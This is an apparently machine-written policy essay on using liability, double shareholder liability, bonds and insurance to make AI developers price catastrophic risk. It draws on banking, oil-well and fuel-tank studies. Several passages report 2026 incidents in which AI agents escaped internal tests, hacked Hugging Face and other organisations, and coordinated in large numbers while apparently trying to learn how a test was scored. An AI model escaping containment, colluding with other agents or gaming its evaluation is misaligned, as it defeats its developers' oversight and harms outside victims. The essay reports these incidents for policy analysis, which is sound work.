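A review before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in response two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, might not cover a repeat. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after certain incidents. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

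Developers make thousands of decisions that no inspector sees, such as how quickly to investigate a strange log entry. The prospect of paying damages or losing customers affects those decisions every day. It also applies to harms too small to lead an official to stop a model.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that society generally does best by using both liability and regulation. Regulators have imperfect information, and lawsuits deter too little when firms might escape them or be unable to pay, so each method can make up for some of the other's faults.

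In a simplified example, two developers each have $200 billion in assets available to pay damages. Each could spend $1 billion a year to halve its yearly chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, from 0.02% to 0.01%. That would prevent $1.6 billion a year in expected harm but save the developer only $20 million a year in expected damages, so neither would spend the money voluntarily.

Each could also spend $100 million a year on safeguards against a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of harm, and could pay for that harm in full. The safeguards would prevent $200 million of expected harm at the first developer, whose agents are skilled hackers, but only $20 million at the second, whose agents are poor hackers. The developers know this, but the regulator cannot tell them apart.

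| | Who buys the pandemic safeguards | Who buys the cyber safeguards | Net gain to society, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Neither | The first developer | 0.10 |
| Rules only | Both | Both | 1.22 |
| A rule for pandemics and liability for cyberattacks | Both | The first developer | 1.30 |

The rule produces most of the gain because the pandemic is the harm neither company could pay for. Liability adds a little more by letting the developers use what they know. Liability works only if victims can trace a cyberattack and win in court, and if following the rules does not protect a developer from being sued. Anthropic's framework rejects that protection, and Cimino says the draft bill preserves state common law on liability.

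Approval rules also need financial penalties to back them. Defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act would cost a company up to $20 million a day, about a tenth of Anthropic's daily sales in the third quarter. A company that expected to lose its lead by shutting down might prefer to pay. Criminal penalties could apply to the people who make that decision. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

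Sachs's licence would include a power, which no computing contract could override, to pause training or release. Today a developer that pauses may still owe its suppliers billions of dollars, which gives it a reason to dispute the danger. If a pause order suspended those payments, suppliers would bear part of the cost and would probably charge more in advance. The developer would then have less to lose by admitting that its model was unsafe.

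## Do firms take more care when their owners must bear more of the loss?

Damages, premiums, reserves and deferred pay are all based on the assumption that people take more care when an accident would cost them more. Economists can test this when a law changes how much of a loss a firm's owners bear, provided the firms did not choose the change. American legislators have unintentionally created several such tests in banking, oil drilling and fuel storage.

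If accidents fall after a law makes owners bear more of the loss, the firms may have become more careful, or the careless ones may have closed while the rest carried on as before. The public is safer either way. But a law that works mainly by closing weak firms would do little in an industry led by a few very rich firms.

### Charging bank shareholders twice

From the nineteenth century until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If their bank failed, they lost their shares and had to pay its creditors up to the shares' face value. Senator Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, wanted the rule to keep owners and directors out of "hazardous operations".

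In the earlier example, a loss of £15 million wiped out the shareholders' £8 million and left others to bear £7 million. If the whole £8 million had been share capital, double liability would have made the shareholders cover that £7 million. It would also have made the gamble on property loans less attractive, because the shareholders would have owed another £8 million if it failed, cutting their average result from £14 million to £10 million. That still beats the £8 million they would get from the safe assets. Only a charge of more than £12 million on failure would have changed their choice.

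A few states gave the banks they regulated ordinary limited liability instead. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, used this difference to compare about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They matched six states with limited liability to neighbours with double liability, such as Missouri with Kentucky, and kept only banks of similar size. They compared banks only within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the crisis in very different ways.

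| What happened to the bank between 1929 and February 1933 | Double liability | Limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for good | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Taken over by another bank | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Closed and later reopened | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Raised new capital after losses | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Any of these | 29% | 37% |

A takeover was usually a sign of trouble. In 84% of the takeovers with figures, the banks involved wrote down their share capital.

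Share capital was about half of a typical bank's equity, and retained profits were most of the rest. Double liability therefore raised the most that owners could lose by about half, and distress was about a fifth lower under it. If the liability rule had made no difference, a gap this large would have appeared by chance about 3% of the time. The study also adjusted for local conditions by using nationally regulated banks, which had double liability in every state. This widened the gap from 8.4 to 10 percentage points but made the estimate less certain, and a gap like that would have appeared by chance about 10% of the time.

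More capital can make a bank safer because it absorbs losses and because it gives the owners more to lose. Studies of capital requirements struggle to separate these two effects. Double liability separates them, because owners paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so it could not have kept the bank open. The lower failure rate under double liability must therefore have come from how people behaved.

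In 1928 the banks with limited liability had no more debt relative to their assets than the others, and held about as much cash. Aldunate and colleagues conclude that these banks had made riskier loans, or took bigger risks once the first losses arrived, but the accounts are too crude to show which. The recorded causes of closure support this view, since loans not repaid on time explained about three times as much of the difference in closures as heavy withdrawals did.

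This is the most encouraging result for using financial incentives to discipline a developer's self-assessment, because the owners' exposure to losses seems to have reduced a risk that outsiders could not see in the accounts.

### Objections to the bank evidence

States with limited liability might also have had weaker regulators. Aldunate and colleagues scored each state's regulator on matters such as its powers and how often it examined banks. The limited-liability state scored worse in four of the eight pairs and better in two. Controlling for all the measured regulatory differences at once cuts the gap from 8.4 to 6.3 percentage points, though twelve states are too few to support that many controls.

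Risky banks might instead have chosen a state licence to protect their owners. To test this, the study looked only at banks with too little capital to qualify easily for a national licence, and the gap was no smaller. The study cannot rule out that double liability had already discouraged reckless people from opening banks, since the states with the rule had all adopted it by 1893, decades before 1928. Martin Van Buren, as governor of New York, had feared the opposite effect. He warned that double liability could leave banks with shareholders of "low character", since people with money to lose might stay away.

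Earlier studies disagree. The economic historian Richard Grossman (2001) used state-level figures for 1892 to 1930 and found more bank failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930. A later county-level study of 1929 to 1933 found no significant link. Comparing matched individual banks gives better evidence than comparing state averages, and Grossman's data stop in the Depression's first full year. But the studies conflict over crises, when the owners' stake should matter most, so the case for double liability depends heavily on one careful paper.

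Researchers also disagree about whether owners with less to lose make their banks borrow more. *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) found that they do, while other researchers, including the economic historian Howard Bodenhorn, found no effect or the reverse. Either result is possible in theory. Owners who may have to pay again if the bank fails have a reason to borrow less, but depositors who know this will lend to the bank at lower interest rates and may watch it less closely.

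The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (1992) found that courts enforced double liability strictly. Shareholders could not escape it by selling their shares once the bank was in trouble, and in some states a seller remained liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay. Collecting the money was unpopular. During the Depression, bills reached thousands of people who had never run a bank and were already short of money. Legislators soon abolished double liability and relied on federal deposit insurance and closer supervision instead, which Macey and Miller thought was a mistake. The episode suggests that a government may find it hardest to charge shareholders just after the kind of disaster the charge was meant for.

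### Bankers who married before or after a law

In most of these banks, managers and directors owned substantial stakes, so double liability exposed the decision-makers personally. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) tests the effect of this exposure more directly, using bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880.

A banker there could owe money personally if his bank failed. Traditionally, his creditors could also take much of the property his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Suppose two bankers each own $10,000 and each marry a woman with $20,000. The one who married before the law has $30,000 at risk, and the one who married after it has $10,000.

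Banks whose managers married after a law began protecting some family wealth borrowed more and lent more recklessly, sometimes fraudulently. When a long depression began in 1873, these banks lost more of their capital and deposits than other banks did and were slower to admit their losses. The differences were largest where the law protected the most wealth.

Bankers who married later may also have been younger or less experienced, which could explain some of the recklessness, but inexperience would not explain why the effect grew with the amount of property protected. The exit of weak firms explains little of the result, because the study compares how working bankers behaved.

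These managers reported losses late when they had less of their own money at stake, and German banks reported low risk estimates when doing so saved them capital. Owners' exposure to losses may therefore affect how honestly a firm reports its risk as well as how much risk it takes.

### The value of a bank licence

A bank's owners have another reason to take care because they lose its franchise value if it fails. Until the 1970s, American rules restricted where banks could open branches and who could compete with them, which made a licence valuable. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley argued that deposit insurance had caused little trouble for decades because owners did not want to risk losing their licences. As states relaxed the rules, competition made licences less valuable and banks took more risk.

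Keeley compared large banks by the ratio of their market value to their book value, using a high ratio as a sign of a valuable licence. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners could lose money if the bank failed.

Those comparisons have a weakness, because a bank with hidden bad loans would also have a low share price and pay more for its deposits, even if the value of its licence played no part. The changes in state law are better evidence, because legislators did not make them in response to one bank's loans. Keeley's account also explains why double liability might sometimes have no effect. Aldunate and colleagues point out that an extra charge doesn't change the behaviour of owners whose licence is already so valuable that they would never risk it.

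### Texas oil and gas wells

An oil producer must plug the wells it has finished with, or they can leak into groundwater. If the producer goes bankrupt first, the state may have to plug them. A 2001 Texas law therefore required producers to have a bond or similar cover before they could renew their annual operating licences. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums based on a producer's safety record and ability to pay for damage.

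Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. The rule applied to each firm once it renewed its licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not delay the rule by renewing later. A fifth of the producers had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so many of them had very little to lose.

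The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left the industry each year.

| Firms by size | Year from March 2001 | Year from March 2002, when the rule arrived | Year from March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
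| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule drove out small firms and had no visible effect on how many large ones left. Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded, but their output did not measurably change at licence renewals in other years. Many leases changed hands in the month of the owner's renewal and the two months before it. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and some expensive production, which may not have been worth its social cost, stopped.

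Firms that left after the rule took full effect abandoned about 0.025 unplugged wells for each lease they had operated, down from about 0.08. The state acquired about 3 abandoned wells a month instead of 16. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about exits, because it compares the whole industry before and after the rule, and other things could have changed over that time. But abandonment dropped sharply among small firms and showed no clear change among the largest fifth, which supports the view that the rule caused the drop.

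Some of the improvement must have happened because the firms most likely to abandon a well had left the industry. A bond also gives a surviving firm a reason to plug its wells, since the surety can recover the cost from it. The industry-wide rates reflect both effects, but only the second involves a given firm taking more care. Trout adds that insurers generally find it harder to judge how carefully a customer works than how much work it does.

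### Dangerous work that moves to firms with little to lose

A rule in Texas moved wells from small firms to large ones, but without such a rule, wells can go the other way. Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a working paper on California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, where large companies transfer their low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones. These transfers are associated with greater environmental risk.

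The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for the same pattern across American industry in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). From the late 1960s, courts made it easier for workers to sue over diseases that appear years after exposure to a dangerous substance. A large company could limit what it might owe by leaving the dangerous work to a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, with the increase concentrated in hazardous industries.

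The study counted firms, not illnesses, so it does not show that the work became more dangerous. Small firms may also have multiplied in those industries for other reasons. But the study shows how heavier liability can go wrong when it applies only to firms that can pay, because the work can move to firms that can't pay.

### Fuel tanks and the price of cover

Underground fuel tanks provide a test of insurance. A leak can cost more to clean up than a small petrol station is worth, so American law requires tank owners to show that they could pay. Many states set up public funds to help them, which usually charged the same fee for good and bad tanks. Michigan ended its fund in the 1990s, and tank owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old and leak-prone tanks.

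Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the switch to private insurance cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years. Owners closed or replaced their worst tanks sooner because keeping them had become expensive.

Tank owners had cover both before and after the change, so it did not expose them to the full cost of a leak. It made safer tanks cheaper to insure. In a related paper from the same year, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Kunreuther explain why other approaches had worked badly. Small owners could escape fines by going bankrupt, and officials could not inspect enough stations to enforce safety rules. An insurer could ask how old a tank was instead of watching every owner.

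### How far the results reach AI developers

An insurer can look up a fuel tank's age and knows how often old tanks leak, but nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk of causing a pandemic in this way. The studies of Depression-era banks, oil wells and fuel tanks also counted thousands of firms or accidents. About a third of the state-regulated banks got into trouble in four years, so owners and depositors could see their neighbours failing. If five AI developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a pandemic, there would be only a 0.5% chance of one in a decade, and researchers could not tell from the record whether a law had cut that risk by a fifth.

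The Texas results are the hardest to transfer to AI developers, because the rule's visible effects were mostly on firms with almost nothing to lose. Anthropic, which could pay about $200 billion, is more like the largest fifth of producers, whose behaviour hardly changed. A bond or reserve might keep out poorly funded developers of dangerous models. But if liability applied only to the leading developers, they might leave risky uses to small companies that build on their models, as manufacturers seem to have left dangerous work to small firms. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would reduce that incentive by letting victims collect full damages from either the developer or the company that built on its model.

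Double liability would also matter less to an AI developer's owners than it did to a banker. Investors had paid in about $220 billion by the time Anthropic listed its shares. Charging shareholders that amount again would roughly double the money available to victims. The total could cover a cyberattack that did $400 billion of harm, but the extra charge would cover only another 1.4% of the harm from a $16 trillion pandemic. Because the shares are already worth about $2 trillion, the charge would raise the most that owners could lose by about 11%, compared with about 50% for the Depression-era banks. At about $12 a share, each founder would owe about $3 billion, roughly ten times what each received from selling shares in the offering. Most of that could never be collected, because their remaining shares would be worth little by then.

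Keeley's finding makes that $2 trillion look more important because, like the value of a bank licence, it depends on future profits. If competition among developers reduced those profits, the owners would have less to protect and less time to be careful. A policy that encouraged many rivals could make owners less cautious, though it might have other benefits.

The evidence on New England bankers is probably the best guide for AI, because it concerns the people who make decisions and does not depend on weak firms closing. It suggests that putting some of an executive's personal wealth at risk could change what she does and how soon she reports bad news. But those bankers faced kinds of losses they had seen before and could imagine suffering.

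Legislators could still learn something from smaller failures. If a new law raised what developers owed when an AI agent escaped from a test, outside evaluators could count escapes before and after it. A fall would suggest that developers were taking more care to prevent escapes, although they might have improved anyway. The bank study was convincing because it included a comparison with unaffected neighbours. That would be hard to arrange here because the same few developers sell their models in every state.

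## Can anyone put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

Punitive damages, insurance premiums and reserves all depend on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. The earlier examples assumed that a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, but nobody has measured that chance. A better figure could come from past losses, models of how a disaster would unfold, or the views of forecasters and investors.

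### Counting past losses

A car insurer can forecast next year's claims closely because it has records of millions of crashes. An insurer can learn very little from the record of a disaster that has never happened. No AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If the risk were the same every year, that record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any yearly risk up to 53%. Showing that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

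AI models also change faster than claims records build up. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Last year's insurance claims therefore involve much weaker systems.

Banks had far better records, but their estimates of extreme losses still rested on very little evidence. The Basel rules require at least five years of default data, which their formula uses to calculate the loss in the worst year in a thousand. The formula can do this only because regulators assumed how strongly borrowers' fortunes are correlated. For large companies with a 1% probability of default, the default rate in that worst year is 9.0% under the regulators' lowest correlation (12%) and 17.6% under their highest (24%). Even if the rest of the formula is right, a standard test on five annual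 default rates would fail to tell those two correlations apart about 60% of the time.

### Modelling how a disaster would happen

Engineers who lack accident records often break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. Suppose five groups a year try to make a pandemic virus. An AI model gives one in ten of them help they could not have found elsewhere, 2% of those groups succeed in making the virus, and 1% of the viruses spread worldwide. Multiplying the four figures gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a pandemic each year.

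Those figures are invented, and real ones would also be uncertain. If each could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If one mistaken belief, such as that laboratory work is harder than it is, distorted all four, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. The true chance could then be anywhere from 1 in 120 to 1 in 810,000. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such links between steps.

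The model also leaves out any disaster that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, see this as the central difficulty, because analysts cannot assign probabilities to events they cannot list. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating the exercise would identify disasters that nobody had imagined before. It might also calm some fears, since a vague danger can seem less likely once someone has to write down every step.

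Terrorism insurance has been cited as a precedent for pricing catastrophic AI risk. In 2024 the US government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers did not have to estimate how likely such an attack was, which is the harder part for AI.

### Reading a probability from a price

Investors and insurers put their own money behind their estimates, but their prices reflect more than the chance of a loss. Insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10% of the policy limit for AI catastrophe cover, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. If the AI price reflected only expected claims, insurers would expect to pay out the full limit every 10 to 17 years. Much of the price is probably a margin for uncertainty about the risk.

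Catastrophe bonds have the same problem. AI Frontiers reports that investors have historically received the expected loss plus roughly two to five times that amount, so a yearly fee of 12% could imply an expected loss between 2% and 4%. That range is narrower than the pandemic model's, but only because investors can learn from decades of hurricanes and earthquakes.

### How insurers priced other rare disasters

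Trout examined insurers' record with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they price a risk fairly well if they know it exists, even when its likelihood is uncertain, but fail badly when they have not thought of it.

| Risk | First large loss | What insurers did next |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | The attacks of 11 September 2001, with $32.5 billion of insured losses | Excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, until Congress made them offer cover in 2002 and agreed to share the losses |
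| Pandemic, life insurance | COVID-19 | Kept selling cover |
| Pandemic, business interruption | COVID-19 | Disputed claims and tightened exclusions |
| Nuclear accident | Three Mile Island in 1979, with about $71 million of payments | Kept selling cover up to a fixed limit |
| Cyberattack | NotPetya in 2017, with about $3 billion of insured losses | Kept prices stable until 2020, and later excluded attacks by states |

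Before 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. O'Hare airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the September 11 attacks, it paid $6.9 million for $150 million, about 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

Trout treats the September 11 attacks as a risk that neither insurers nor governments had foreseen at all. But IRA bombs in London had already driven British insurers out of terrorism cover, and in 1993 the British government helped set up a special reinsurer, Pool Re. American insurers had eight years to learn from this before the attacks.

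The pandemic evidence also doesn't fit his distinction neatly. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped well, although American insurers' death payments rose by about 15% in 2020. Business-interruption insurers took heavy losses, and Trout says that many thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. That happened in Britain, where the Supreme Court largely sided with policyholders in 2021. American courts mostly sided with insurers, many of whom had used a standard virus exclusion written in 2006, after the SARS outbreak. Those insurers had foreseen the danger and refused to cover it, so they never had to price it.

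For cyber insurance, Trout relies on the low share of premiums that insurers paid out in 2017 despite the NotPetya attack. But the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for that attack under its property policies, so nearly half the insured loss fell outside cyber insurance. The cyber insurers' good year is therefore weak evidence that they had priced such an attack correctly. Merck's insurers argued that NotPetya was an act of war, lost in court and settled in 2024. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, insurers now widely exclude attacks by states, following bulletins from the Lloyd's of London market.

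The strongest evidence for insurers' judgment comes from nuclear power. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen used a step-by-step model to estimate that a reactor would suffer serious core damage once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers were assuming a rate of once in 400 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

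Over the longer record, five large power reactors have suffered major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 4,000. By that count, the insurers' figure was ten times too high and the government's was five times too low. The insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, which owners later made safer, and their premiums presumably included a margin for uncertainty. They also limited their possible losses by limiting the private cover for each site, which was $60 million in 1957 (roughly $700 million in today's money) and is now $500 million.

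Insurers now know about AI-assisted weapons and rogue agents, so by Trout's reasoning they should be able to price these risks. But the virus exclusion and the withdrawal from terrorism cover suggest that insurers may refuse to cover them.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, insurers had little evidence of AI agents attacking outsiders on their own. That month, Anadolu Agency also reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

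The incidents show that such escapes happen and that developers can be slow to notice them. Satter and Seetharaman (2026) report in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for 2 Months Before Major Hack* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site since May. The Anthropic breaches dated back to April. A public record of such incidents compiled at the end of June would have missed both.

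AI agents' failures can be connected. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the Hugging Face attack after exchanging messages. A risk model that gave each agent an independent 10% chance of joining would have predicted about 120 participants and put the chance of 700 near zero.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. To turn them into a rate, an insurer would need to know how many similar tests ended safely and how many breaches went unnoticed. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which is unlike ordinary use, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An insurer also can't infer much about the risk of a man-made virus from an agent's escape.

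Stewarts notes that Hugging Face announced it had contained the breach. Small losses are a poor guide to large ones. Suppose insurers recorded ten AI losses above $1 million in a year and wanted to estimate how often one would exceed $100 billion. They might assume that each tenfold increase in size makes a loss rarer by a constant factor.

| How much rarer each tenfold larger loss is | Expected frequency of a loss above $100 billion |
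|---|---|
| About 3 times | Once in 32 years |
| 10 times | Once in 10,000 years |
| About 32 times | Once in 3 million years |

An insurer cannot determine which row is right from only ten losses. More incidents would help only if they resembled the catastrophe in question. RAND finds that misinformation dominates the AI incidents on record and that lawsuits are concentrated in intellectual property. The insurance economist Martin Eling counted incidents and lawsuits in four databases and found growth of 30% to 62% a year, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He warns against treating those rates as estimates of losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and more reporting.

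RAND describes five ways losses can build up across types of insurance, which matter because an insurer may be exposed to one event through several policies without knowing it. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim could claim on its cyber policy, which typically covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. Stewarts thinks the company that ran the agent might claim on its own cyber policy or its professional errors cover, though either claim could fail. An insurer that had sold all three policies as unrelated risks could face three claims at once.

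A fault in a popular model would multiply that problem, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply over 80% of business deployments. They estimate that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers might suddenly withdraw cover, as they did after 2001. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some industry figures call the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, which is Trout's business. But the report's co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of their employers' products.

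### How far apart the estimates are

Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ in size and in the outcome and period they cover. The last column converts each one to a yearly chance, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Estimate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 1 in 3,600 |
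| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | The same | 12% | 1 in 610 |
| Survey of published AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,950 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2024 | AI causes extinction within 30 years | 10% to 20% | 1 in 285 to 1 in 135 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% | No period given |
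| Specialists in biology and security, 2025 | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000, if AI matches expert virologists | 1.5% a year | 1 in 67 |

The group figures are medians, which hide wide disagreement. Some well-informed people reject the premise of the high estimates. *Artificial intelligence on trial*, by Loughran and Jones, contrasts these estimates with the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades. Insurers would then have time to learn from smaller losses, as they have with other inventions.

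The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran both the 2022 tournament and the 2025 study of epidemics. The epidemic study would be more useful to an insurer, because its forecasts cover a measurable event over a set period and under a stated condition. The specialists put the yearly risk at 0.3% without such AI and 1.5% with it, and thought that safeguards could bring the higher figure down to 0.4%. An insurer could use these estimates to price the extra risk and work out how much the safeguards are worth.

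Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress, however. In the 2022 tournament, those with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one. Most of the epidemic specialists expected AI to match expert virologists only after 2030, but a test found that an OpenAI model already had. Someone who underestimated AI's progress might still be right about its danger, but these errors give a reason to doubt the lowest estimates of it.

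### A rough price or none

The case for using a rough number is that charging nothing treats the expected loss as zero. If the disaster cost only $16 trillion, even the 1 in 3,600 estimate would justify charging the industry $4.4 billion a year, and the specialists' 1 in 610 would justify $26 billion. The deaths of a tenth of humanity would cost far more than $16 trillion.

The table uses the same safeguard as before, which halves a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic and so prevents $800 million of expected harm a year. The developer again has $200 billion in assets available to pay damages.

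| Yearly charge for the pandemic risk | Most the developer would spend on the safeguard each year |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| $160 million, ten times too low | $90 million |
| $1.6 billion, the correct price | About $800 million |
| $16 billion, ten times too high | About $8 billion |

Even if the price is ten times too low, the developer will be willing to spend nine times as much on the safeguard as it would with no charge. But a price that is ten times too high could make it waste billions or abandon a model whose benefits exceed its risks. A rough price is therefore clearly better than no charge only if it is unlikely to be far too high.

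A published estimate also lets critics challenge its assumptions. Someone who thinks an AI model would help fewer than one in ten groups can change that figure and recalculate, which isn't possible when a developer states only that the risk is acceptable.

The objection is that people may trust the number too much. The summary of Rasmussen's study compared the danger from reactors to the danger from meteorites. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of that summary, after reviewers found that the study had understated its own uncertainty. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. AI insurance may already be giving people similar comfort. The Hindustan Times article reports that insurers are selling policies to the major AI companies to reassure nervous regulators and investors. Policies this small are not evidence about the risk of pandemics.

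A charge can also look like permission. In an experiment, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli nurseries fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for the extra time. An AI developer that paid a yearly charge for catastrophic risk might feel entitled to take that risk, and a government that collected the charge might be reluctant to stop the developer and lose the revenue.

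Regulators can reduce both problems by using the estimate to set a charge but not accepting it as proof of safety. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events society will not accept. A nuclear plant must withstand the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe, however unlikely its owner thinks that is. For AI, a fixed requirement might be that a model must not give usable help with a pandemic virus, whatever the developer has paid. Testers cannot yet guarantee this, because nobody understands the inner workings of current models as well as engineers understand a cooling system.
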